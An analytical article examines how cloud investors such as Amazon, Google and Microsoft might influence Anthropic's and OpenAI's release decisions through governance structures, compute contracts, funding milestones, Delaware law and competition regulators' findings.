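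Trustees may not need technical expertise to stand up to an investor. People with established careers elsewhere and no financial interest in Anthropic have little reason to please Amazon. But they would have to know that someone was rushing a release, and their formal role gives them a limited view of such decisions. Anthropic stated in its registration statement that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees act mainly by giving advice and choosing directors. If a manager cut a week of testing to stay on good terms with a cloud provider, the trustees would probably never hear of it.

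The governance documents are more likely to catch large, formal steps. The charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops suggests that the notice was meant to give the trust time to prevent such a step through its directors.

When Anthropic explained the trust, it wrote that it did not think the legal latitude a public benefit corporation gives its directors was enough. Ordinarily, shareholders elect those directors and can replace any who use that latitude in ways they dislike. The trust removes most of the risk of being replaced by shareholders for the four directors it elects.

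Nothing forces directors to use their latitude. Cornell professor Sarah Kreps said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press article republished by ABC News. Delaware law allows only shareholders with a large enough holding to sue directors for failing to balance the company's purposes. Amazon could bring such a case, but a member of the public harmed by a rushed release could not.

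### OpenAI's nonprofit and Microsoft

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take outside investment, and the nonprofit's board controlled that company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money. The company warned them that its duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board and no vote on its members. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and the board had the right to decide when OpenAI had achieved it.

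On paper, OpenAI's governance structure gave a cloud investor almost no control. The board could dismiss the chief executive without Microsoft's agreement, and it did so in November 2023, although he returned within days. Microsoft then received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this structure with a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit, which it renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. It received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, so its control comes from special rights rather than the size of its stake. Microsoft cannot elect a director with its shares. It may have more influence over a merger or a change to the charter, because Delaware law generally requires a shareholder vote on those.

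Delaware's attorney general, who had to review the change, obtained several commitments on safety. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. A committee of the foundation's board can require safety measures and can halt the release of a model. OpenAI's rules on safety are stricter than the balancing duty of Anthropic's directors.

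OpenAI's foundation and the company had almost the same board when the new structure began, which weakens the foundation's oversight. Only Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sat on the foundation's board without also being a director of the company. Largely the same people therefore oversee OpenAI for the foundation and approve the company's business plans and compute contracts. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its directors, which makes them more independent of Anthropic's business plans but probably less well informed about them.

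### The levers that remain

The governance documents deal with board seats, votes and vetoes. An investor might still influence a lab through the price or supply of compute, or by promising more money.

| Lever | Amazon and Google at Anthropic | Microsoft at OpenAI since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Closed | Closed |
| Vote on directors | Closed | Closed |
| Veto | Closed, except over changes that would harm Class N shares | Mostly closed; some influence in votes that the law requires |
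| Price of compute | Open | Open |
| Supply of compute | Open | Open |
| Further funding | Open | Open |

Contracts can also give an investor rights that its shares do not. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay rent, but adds that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company. When Microsoft rescued Apple in 1997, it took non-voting shares, as Lichtenberg recalls, but as part of the same deal Apple agreed to make Microsoft's Internet Explorer the default browser on its computers.

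An investor can also threaten to sell. Amazon's Anthropic shares were worth about $161 billion at the listing price, roughly twice what the public offering raised. A quick sale would probably push the share price down and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in stock. Amazon would also lose a lot of money, so the threat would not be very credible in a dispute over one release.

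The governance documents can still affect how a lab responds to these levers. In the bargaining example earlier, the lab gave up tests worth $2 billion to it because a late building would have cost it $3 billion. Suppose the tests would also spare the public $2 billion of harm. Directors who gave that harm full weight would value the tests at $4 billion and accept the delay. A trust or foundation can appoint directors who are willing to refuse an investor, but it cannot supply the missing building, so the lab would still lose $3 billion.

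### When Delaware law treats a minority investor as a controller

Both labs are Delaware companies, and under Delaware law a controlling shareholder has a special duty to be loyal to the company and its other shareholders. A court can examine a deal that the controller pushed through for its own benefit. A shareholder with most of the votes is a controller. For many years, judges decided case by case whether a smaller investor was one too.

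The 2018 decision in *Basho Technologies Holdco B v. Georgetown Basho Investors* shows how an investor could use contractual rights to control a company's financing. Basho made database software and was running short of cash. Georgetown, one of its investors, had a contractual right to block new financing and used it to cut Basho off from other funding until the company had little choice but to accept Georgetown's terms. Basho later failed. The judge, Travis Laster, held that Georgetown had controlled the company for the purposes of that financing and had breached its duties.

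Laster's list of possible sources of control included a commercial relationship that gave an investor leverage, such as being a key supplier. That describes a cloud investor fairly well. Driving a hard bargain or exercising a contractual right does not by itself make an investor a controller. But if Amazon had held back capacity until Anthropic accepted a contract that favoured Amazon, another shareholder could have used the reasoning in *Basho* to argue that Amazon controlled Anthropic for that transaction, even without a majority of the votes. The argument would have been harder to make about a model's release date, since a release is not a deal between the two companies.

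Delaware's legislature narrowed the test in March 2025. An investor now counts as a controlling shareholder only if it meets one of three conditions:

- it holds a majority of the votes in the election of directors
- it has the right to choose a majority of the board
- it holds at least a third of those votes and also has managerial authority that gives it power equivalent to a majority holder's

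Being a key supplier can no longer make up for a lack of votes. Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic's board elections, so they do not qualify, however much compute Anthropic buys from them. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was below a third when the new structure began, and the foundation chooses the directors anyway.

The statute determines who owes a controller's duties, and an investor can have considerable influence without owing them. A shareholder who believed Amazon had pushed Anthropic into a bad decision could still sue Anthropic's directors, or accuse Amazon of knowingly helping them breach their duties. Either claim would require proof that the directors had done something wrong, and a board that gave in to Amazon to protect its supply of compute could reasonably answer that it had acted in the company's interest.

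## What the investment and computing contracts commit each side to

A lab's board would give in to a cloud provider mainly because of the promises in their contracts and what the lab would lose if the provider carried them out badly. Anthropic published many of its contracts, with large parts blacked out, when it listed its shares. OpenAI has announced the main terms of its deals with Microsoft and Amazon.

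### What Amazon and Google have invested

Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic through convertible notes. In April 2026, it bought $5 billion of non-voting preferred shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more. It invested $5 billion of that in Anthropic's next funding round, leaving up to $15 billion, according to calculations from Amazon's accounts in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

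Google had invested more than $3 billion by early 2025. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that Google would add $10 billion at once and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found that by the time Anthropic filed to list its shares, the $30 billion still on offer had fallen to up to $20 billion, none of it drawn by 30 June. This is probably because Google bought $10 billion of shares in the same funding round as Amazon, and the purchase counted against its promise. That would fit Lichtenberg's total of $51 billion for the two companies.

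Google bought shares in the $26 billion private sale alongside the listing. That purchase, also about $10 billion, reduced the remaining financing again. Anthropic named Google and Microsoft among the sale's seven buyers, but not Amazon.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested before 2026 | $8bn | more than $3bn |
| Paid under the spring 2026 agreement | $5bn | $10bn |
| Promised in addition | up to $20bn | up to $30bn |
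| Invested since, reducing that promise | $5bn | probably $20bn |
| Still conditional | $15bn | probably about $10bn |

Google's April purchase valued Anthropic at $350 billion, the same as in a February funding round. Less than five weeks later, other investors valued the company at $965 billion. Anthropic was growing very fast, so some of the difference may reflect news from those weeks. But Anthropic also needed computing capacity, and it may have sold shares cheaply to companies that could supply it, which is the kind of concession hold-up theory predicts.

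### What the milestones measure

The remaining money from both companies depends on milestones, but the milestones differ. Google's depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months and partly on conditions in compute agreements with other companies. Google can defer the part tied to revenue if Anthropic misses a target. According to Zinner, Anthropic said it had historically exceeded the targets, and it can ask for the money until December 2030.

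Amazon's $15 billion comes in blocks of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for the amount of computing capacity in the two companies' commercial agreements, according to the later filing. When the deal was announced, Ars Technica's *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, called these "commercial milestones", which sounds like a sales target. Anthropic could presumably reach the milestones by using more chips for research, although it would still need to pay for those chips.

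Outsiders can't check how demanding these terms are. Rijo found that Anthropic had redacted Google's revenue targets and the units of capacity that trigger Amazon's funding. US securities rules let a company withhold terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors.

### How a milestone could hurry a lab

Suppose a lab has earned $9.8 billion over the past year, and an investor will pay it $5 billion in January if the total passes $10 billion. In early December, the lab finishes a model that would bring in $300 million by the new year. Its safety team wants to test the model until February. The managers know that waiting would delay both the sales and the $5 billion, and they have a large compute bill due in January, so they release the model in December. The investor did not ask them to and may not have known that the model was ready.

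The incentive is strongest when a lab is close to the target and short of cash, and it disappears if the lab is sure to pass or miss the target anyway. Measuring revenue over 12 months also weakens the effect of any one release, because a few weeks of extra sales add little to the total.

In late 2026, the milestone probably gave Anthropic only a weak incentive to hurry. If Google deferred $5 billion for six months and Anthropic borrowed the money elsewhere at 9% a year, it would pay $225 million in interest. Rijo reported that Anthropic pays 9% on notes it can issue to the chip designer Broadcom, so the rate is realistic. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter. It would lose far more from a long delay in sales than from the deferred instalment, so its managers would hardly need the milestone to make them hurry.

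Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it raised another $117.6 billion, before fees, from the listing and the private sale. The $25 billion or so that Amazon and Google can still withhold is about a tenth of those two sums combined. Anthropic had much less money when it negotiated these deals in the spring, but still enough to bargain, since it had raised $30 billion in February, according to Fortune (2026). ALZA, by contrast, was almost out of cash when it signed with Ciba-Geigy.

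### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than the investments. In early November 2026 it put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Sean calculated that Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for about 31% of that (2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

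| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After such a breach, or for any block of capacity not delivered |
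| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5bn | into 2029 | 90 days' notice, starting in early 2027 |

Anthropic must pay the three cloud investors agreed minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's AI chips (TPUs) between 2028 and 2031. It left that estimate out of its table of commitments because the amount depends on what the suppliers deliver.

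These terms make the civil society coalition's argument that a lab can be tied to a provider without an exclusivity clause look stronger in 2026 than it did in 2024. The trade association CCIA, on the other side of the dispute, was right that Anthropic could find other partners, because it has since signed with many. But Anthropic must still pay the earlier ones. If it moved all its work off Amazon's cloud in 2027, it would still owe Amazon most of the $110 billion, as well as the cost of new capacity.

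The commitments also create commercial pressure whoever the supplier is. Of the total, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Sean notes that Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue was slightly less than that. Anthropic could pay the first year's bills from savings, but its cash after the listing covers little more than a quarter of the total, so it has to sell much more to pay the rest. EconoTimes reported that Mitchell Green of the investment firm Lead Edge Capital raised the same concern before the listing.

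Anthropic had its own reasons for signing these contracts, since it expected demand to grow and wanted compute for research. It has made similar commitments to companies that own little or none of it. Its leases of Broadcom's equipment come to $161.2 billion, more than its minimum commitment to any cloud investor (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*).

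The contracts also change often. Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between Anthropic's first filing and its amendment, and the two companies had been revising the agreement since March. In almost any month, then, staff deciding when to release a model could have colleagues who are negotiating with Google. That makes the anticipation described earlier more plausible than if the companies negotiated once every five years.

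### Sales through the cloud marketplaces

Anthropic also depends on the cloud providers to reach customers. Their marketplaces accounted for 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes. In the first nine months of 2026 the share was 44%, or roughly $14.6 billion. It was 48% in the first half of the year, which implies that it fell to about 40% in the third quarter, when direct sales were growing faster than marketplace sales.

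The providers bill these customers and pass the money to Anthropic, minus their fee. Anthropic signs its own contracts with the customers, Rijo reports, so it would know whom to contact if a provider stopped selling Claude. Some customers would probably leave anyway, because buying through a marketplace saves a large company from approving and paying a new supplier.

A provider could hurt Anthropic without removing Claude from its marketplace. It might recommend its own models more prominently, raise its fee, or pay its sales staff more for selling a competitor's models. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distributors and competitors at once, and they would have these options because they run marketplaces as well as compete with Anthropic.

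Marketplaces also make it easier for customers to switch. A business that buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock can try another lab's model under the same account. If Anthropic spends two more months on testing, some of these customers may use a competitor's newer model in the meantime. This gives Anthropic a reason to release early even if Amazon treats every model on Bedrock alike.

Amazon has further financial leverage over Anthropic through interest-free notes, on which Anthropic still owes $6.2 billion. Amazon's ownership cap has stopped it converting these notes into shares. Zinner explains that when the notes fall due, Amazon can choose to subtract the debt from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. This is a minor risk for a company with Anthropic's cash, but it would matter far more to a lab that needed each month's receipts to pay its staff.

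### What gives Anthropic leverage

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD, and it told investors that it manages them as "a single, fungible pool", as Rijo reported. If work can move freely between them, a construction delay at one supplier does less harm. But engineers usually have to adapt software to each kind of chip, so some jobs will move more easily than others.

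In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy about $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud. SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that makes the Grok models, is due to supply far more in the short term. Once it has delivered everything, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft together average about $34 billion a year. SpaceXAI, which Anthropic has not named as a shareholder, could therefore soon be supplying as much computing, by price, as those minimums guarantee to all three cloud investors combined.

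However, SpaceXAI is not a dependable replacement for them, because either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in January and March 2027. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Elon Musk writing of the original deal, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." If SpaceXAI needed the chips for its own models, Anthropic could lose this capacity during a dispute with someone else.

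Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 give some idea of what replacement capacity costs. It spent $5.0 billion, roughly half of its compute and infrastructure bill, on compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic said this compute cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts. According to Rijo, it gave this expense and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations as the two main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic could evidently find and afford a lot of compute at short notice, despite the higher price.

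Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, similarly said in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that Anthropic's several suppliers gave it "some cushion, but not unlimited cushion". He also distinguished between capacity that a lab has under contract and capacity that has power and permits. A cloud provider's leverage depends mostly on the second kind, because Anthropic cannot train a model in a building without electricity. Even Microsoft told its investors in October 2026 that some of the capacity it rents was arriving late.

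Amazon needs Anthropic as a customer for its chips. Nvidia dominates the AI chip market, so Amazon has to persuade buyers that its Trainium chips are good enough for frontier models, and those buyers would ask why if Anthropic stopped using them. When the two companies extended their partnership in April 2026, Anthropic said it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. It also secured up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Amazon said Anthropic's spending would cover current and future generations of Trainium.

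The providers' income from these contracts is small relative to their total revenue. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding it Up* that each supplier's Anthropic contract brings in a yearly average of 1.5% of total revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Amazon could do without that income more easily than Anthropic could do without Amazon's data centres. But the contract also makes up about 19% of the order backlog at Amazon's cloud business, which Amazon's shareholders watch closely.

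Amazon's stake gives it a stronger reason to avoid hurting Anthropic. At the end of September 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion. A 10% fall in that value would cost it about $24 billion, more than two average years of Anthropic's minimum payments. A large stake also made the investor in the bargaining example less willing to carry out a threat. Amazon would presumably still use small delays or a tougher price, which would barely affect the value of its Anthropic shares.

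Google has also taken on risk to sell its chips. It has agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026). If the tenants failed, Google could have to pay their rent. It therefore has a reason to keep its chip customers in business and to want them to earn enough to pay the rent themselves.

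### The price of Microsoft's consent

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 is a clearer example of a cloud investor using its position. OpenAI wanted to replace its capped-profit company with one that could issue ordinary shares. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, was entitled to part of the old company's profits, and OpenAI needed Microsoft to exchange that right for shares. This gave Microsoft an effective veto over the plan, although it had no seat on the board.

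OpenAI also faced a deadline from SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that had agreed to lead a $40 billion investment but could cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. SoftBank owned no large cloud platform, so its condition shows that other investors can also use funding to set a deadline for one of a lab's most important decisions. The deadline also strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position, since each month of negotiation brought OpenAI closer to losing $20 billion.

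Microsoft and OpenAI announced their agreement on 28 October 2025, the day the new structure took effect.

| Subject | What Microsoft obtained or kept | What Microsoft gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | About 27% of the new company, then worth about $135bn | Its rights under the old profit-sharing arrangement |
| Cloud spending | OpenAI's promise to buy another $250bn of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud | The right to match any rival offer to supply OpenAI's compute |
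| Models and products | A licence until 2032, including models made after AGI | Any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware |
| Sales | Azure as the only cloud selling OpenAI's models to software developers, until AGI | Exclusivity over OpenAI's other products |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Continued payments until AGI | Faster payment, since OpenAI could spread the sums over more years |

Both companies gained something they wanted, and Microsoft would have expected a large stake in any fair exchange because its earlier money and computing had helped make OpenAI valuable. The table therefore does not show how much of what Microsoft received was a premium for its consent. The most likely premium is OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of services, because OpenAI could have turned profit rights into shares without it.

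Under the old terms, OpenAI's nonprofit board could in principle have cut Microsoft off from the most powerful models by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts has to verify that declaration, and Microsoft keeps its licence to the models afterwards. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI, yet it obtained the removal of a safeguard that OpenAI had once presented as part of its mission.

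The episode shows that a lab can trade away part of its governance when it needs an investor's agreement. The governance documents described earlier can prevent an investor from voting on such a change, but not the directors from agreeing to it in exchange for something else. The safeguard was awkward to use, though, and a panel may judge the question more fairly than a board with money at stake. The new terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies, so it and the lab each became freer to compete with the other.

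The effect on the speed of commercialisation is less clear. OpenAI had to earn more to meet a $250 billion bill, and Microsoft would gain from extra sales through its share of OpenAI's revenue, which Morningstar's analyst put at 20%, as well as from any gain on its shares and the rent for its machines. But the revenue payments were to stop once the panel verified AGI, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to reach that point sooner and Microsoft one to prefer that it came later.

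### The April 2026 amendment

In February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon, another of its investors, announced a partnership that included selling OpenAI's agent-building tools on Amazon's cloud. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action because it thought the arrangement might breach its remaining exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models. If the report was right, Microsoft was pushing against wider sale of OpenAI's products. It stood to gain from higher OpenAI sales only if customers bought through Azure.

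The amendment Microsoft and OpenAI announced in April 2026 settled the matter largely in OpenAI's favour. It lets OpenAI sell on any cloud and makes Microsoft's licence, which still runs until 2032, non-exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue at the same percentage until 2030, whether or not anyone achieves AGI, but they now stop if they reach a fixed total. Microsoft no longer has to share its revenue from OpenAI's models with OpenAI.

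The cap weakens one of Microsoft's reasons to want more sales. Once OpenAI has paid the full amount, Microsoft gains from further sales only through its shares and OpenAI's spending on Azure. Dropping the link to AGI also removes Microsoft's incentive to want a late verdict from the panel.

OpenAI's products must still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. This is stricter than a parity clause, which would require a lab to offer its models on a partner's cloud as early and in as good a form as elsewhere. Neither clause obliges a lab to release anything by a certain date. The Azure-first clause could even delay a launch if OpenAI finished a product before Azure was ready for it.

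OpenAI won these concessions less than six months after the restructuring. By then it had other suppliers and investors, and it accounted for a large share of Microsoft's AI revenue. Resource dependence theory predicts this result, because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft and harder for Microsoft to replace.

### Amazon's investment in OpenAI

Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI resembled its deals with Anthropic. Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion when OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI expanded an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years and promised to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

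The companies did not list the conditions when they announced the deal. The Information had reported shortly before that the later payment might depend on OpenAI listing its shares or achieving AGI. Either condition would create different incentives from Google's revenue targets for Anthropic. A company that wants to list has to show investors strong sales and a plausible path to profit, so it has reasons to launch products in the months before. An AGI condition would reward research progress, and a lab could meet it without selling the model. It might still encourage a lab to rush a training run or declare success too early.

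The deal also makes Amazon less dependent on Anthropic to prove that Trainium chips work, because OpenAI is now a second large buyer. It gives Amazon another customer for a building that Anthropic wants, too, so Amazon has less to lose if it delivers late to Anthropic. But because Amazon has a stake in both labs, it has less reason to want either of them to rush out a model to beat the other.

### What the public contracts leave out

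Outsiders can see more of Anthropic's contracts than of OpenAI's, but large gaps remain. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with filings that Anthropic's partners made in 2026. It identified 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and data-centre hosts, but both sides named each other in only four. Alphabet referred to Anthropic as "a private company", and Microsoft did not name it.

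Non-voting shares make Amazon's and Google's dealings with Anthropic harder to trace. Anthropic's prospectus has one section on its main shareholders and another on its dealings with people and companies close to it, and inclusion in both depends on voting shares. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Amazon and Google fall outside these sections, which are designed to show such ties, even though they are among Anthropic's largest owners and suppliers. Readers have to piece the dealings together from the financial notes and exhibits.

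Under the public terms, Google can defer money if Anthropic's revenue disappoints, Amazon can recover certain loans from payments it owes, and Anthropic must pay all three cloud investors for years even if it stops using their machines. The conditions that Zinner and Rijo describe concern revenue and computing capacity, not model release dates. A blacked-out passage could contain a release date, but a company would find it hard to argue that a deadline for releasing its main product was immaterial to investors.

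It is much harder to tell from the contracts whether anyone has used these powers. Anthropic had not drawn any of Google's conditional financing by the end of June 2026, so Google had not yet had a payment to defer. If Anthropic later missed a target and Google paid anyway, the contract would look the same. The evidence that mattered would be what Google's staff said when they agreed to pay, and whether Anthropic's managers offered anything in return. It would be in emails, meeting notes and the memories of the people involved. Companies do not file such evidence with a prospectus, but a regulator or a court can demand it.

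## What regulators found when they could demand documents

Two competition authorities have used their powers to demand documents from the labs and their cloud investors. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, and its staff reported in January 2025. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships, along with Microsoft's much smaller deal with Mistral, and decided the four cases between May 2024 and March 2025. Both authorities were investigating whether the deals could harm competition, not whether an investor could make a lab less careful, so they learned more about whether a cloud investor can influence a lab than about the direction of that influence.

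### What the FTC asked for

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order companies to answer questions and hand over documents even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which supplied material until that September. FTC staff used this material and public information up to January 2025 to write *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

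The orders required each company to describe its influence over its partner and how the two interacted on business decisions, including decisions to launch, price or discontinue a product. Each company also had to list the subjects and dates of regular meetings. The orders would probably have covered a written request to release a model sooner.

The staff published much less than they collected. To protect trade secrets, they usually wrote that "at least one" partnership had a given term, without naming the partnership, and they blacked out parts of the documents they quoted. They published no example of a provider getting a lab to change a release date. But they did not say they had looked for one and found nothing, so the absence is only weak evidence that it never happened.

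### Rights to consult and to know in advance

In at least one partnership, the provider's senior executives could consult with or advise the lab, and in at least one the provider received advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff thought such rights might let a provider influence a lab. They added that providers had used them to differing extents, and that some rights had more potential than others to affect a lab's daily operations.

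Advance notice makes a right to consult more useful because the investor can object while the lab's managers can still change their minds. Anthropic's charter gave its trustees notice of certain steps, apparently for the same reason. But an investor might use early notice only to prepare its data centres and sales staff, and the FTC staff did not publish how any provider used it.

### Parity clauses and the date of a release

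The FTC staff found that in at least one partnership, a parity clause effectively stopped the lab from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. The clause also stopped the lab from reserving a substantially better model for customers who bought from it directly. One provider listed several kinds of parity it had sought, covering features, prices, marketing and salespeople's pay. Its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time the lab released them.

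A parity clause, like the Azure-first clause in OpenAI's contract, can delay a release because the lab may have to wait for the provider's engineers. It cannot speed up a release, because a provider that is ready first has no right to launch.

A joint launch can add commercial pressure because the two companies have to agree on a date. The provider then assigns engineers, briefs its sales staff and perhaps tells its largest customers. If the lab's safety team asks for three more weeks, granting the request means disrupting the plans of the company that supplies the lab's compute. A lab that launched alone could postpone without telling anyone outside.

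The clause may also lead a lab to release a model more widely than it would choose. A lab that is unsure how people will use a new model might prefer to offer it first on its own service, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model quickly. Under a strict parity clause, it would have to offer the model to the provider's customers on the same day or hold it back from everyone. The FTC staff did not publish the wording that determines whether a small trial counts as a release.

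The provider with the "core ask" evidently did not want other sellers to get the models first. This concern gives it no particular reason to want an early launch, because it can get equal treatment whatever the launch date.

### Spending, information and the cost of leaving

The documents gave FTC staff the impression that several companies saw a cloud provider's investment in a lab as linked to the lab's spending on cloud services. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. By contrast, one cloud provider had said publicly that its investment in a lab was separate from the lab's promise to buy cloud services, and that different teams handled the two.

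Another provider's internal papers support the assumption in the earlier bargaining example that delivering a building late costs the provider little, because another customer would rent it. This provider noted that it took little risk in building infrastructure for its partner, since it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the lab ran out of money. In 2023, demand was high enough that a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that wanted AI chips for short periods. At least while chips were that scarce, a provider could have let a lab wait without losing much rent. The staff published no case in which a provider delayed a lab's capacity to get its way.

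The partnerships also gave providers a close view of the labs' business. At least one provider had access to its partner's customer numbers and looked at revenue trends every week. At least one contract required the two companies to exchange financial and performance information. A provider with these figures would soon notice if a lab's sales slowed because it was holding back a model. This makes it more plausible that labs act in anticipation of an investor's reaction, since managers have more reason to worry about that reaction when the investor can see what they are doing.

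Providers also learned how the labs build models. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other. One provider had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them, and one described partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. This access could lead a lab to commercialise sooner even if the provider didn't intend it. If a provider is learning the lab's methods, the lab's lead over it shrinks, and the lab has more to lose by holding back a finished model. The startups that Katila and colleagues studied defended themselves with secrecy and timing, and partnerships like these weaken both defences.

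Neither CCIA nor the civil society coalition had said how long a lab would need to change clouds, but FTC staff found a rough figure for OpenAI. The company agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud. In December 2020, 17 months later, a programmer labelled an update to OpenAI's public code "move to azure". The whole move may have taken less time, since the code was for GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI had little reason to move quickly.

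Chips can make switching clouds even harder. Amazon and Google rented out their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a lab that left either cloud would also have to adapt its software to different chips. Anthropic has since reduced this problem by using several kinds of chips.

### Two commissioners' objections

Two Republican commissioners voted to publish the report but objected to its fifth section, where the staff discussed how the partnerships might affect competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Ferguson thought the study, which had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships, was too limited to support broad conclusions. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner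 Melissa Holyoak*, shared those concerns but wrote that the report "leaves no doubt" about the significant roles that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play in shaping AI products and markets.

Their objection applies to the staff's views on switching costs and on what a provider might do with a lab's information, not to the contract terms. The staff were also cautious about those terms, warning that a term found in one partnership might be missing from another. They added that they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis or assessed whether anyone had broken the law.

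Holyoak suggested that later work examine whether contracts between cloud providers and labs contain design requirements that change what consumers get. Holyoak was worried about censorship, but such a study would also show whether any contract sets terms for safety testing or release.

### How the UK test covers dependence

The CMA can review a deal only if one company gains some degree of control over another. An investor with a controlling interest has legal control. An investor with de facto control can determine the company's policy in practice, even without a majority of the votes. To have material influence, an investor only needs to be able to affect that policy significantly. Policy means how the company manages its business, including its strategy and commercial objectives, so it would include a decision about when and how widely to sell a model.

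The CMA first applied its material influence test to an AI partnership in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024). An investor can gain material influence through votes or board seats, or as a supplier or lender, for example if it could threaten to withdraw loans unless the company followed a certain policy. The CMA may even consider whether a company would be less keen on a strategy because it expected conflict with the investor. This is close to Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, and officials therefore do not have to find that the investor made a threat.

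The CMA then explained in the decision that an agreement to supply compute can give a provider material influence if it makes the lab so dependent that the provider can affect the lab's commercial policy. The CMA would look at whether the agreement locks the lab in by requiring exclusivity or limits its freedom in other ways, such as by restricting how it sells its technology. The same reasoning applies to an agreement to sell a lab's models through a provider's marketplace. The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* that a provider could meet this test without owning any shares.

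Microsoft did not meet the CMA's test for material influence over Mistral. Its €15 million investment would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares. Mistral had agreed to buy only a modest part of its compute from Microsoft, and it also sold its models through Amazon and others. No term of the deal required Mistral to get Microsoft's consent for a commercial decision. The coalition had suggested that Microsoft caused Mistral to start moving away from open models. The CMA did not discuss Mistral's reasons for that change, but a lab that relied so little on Microsoft would have had little reason to yield to it.

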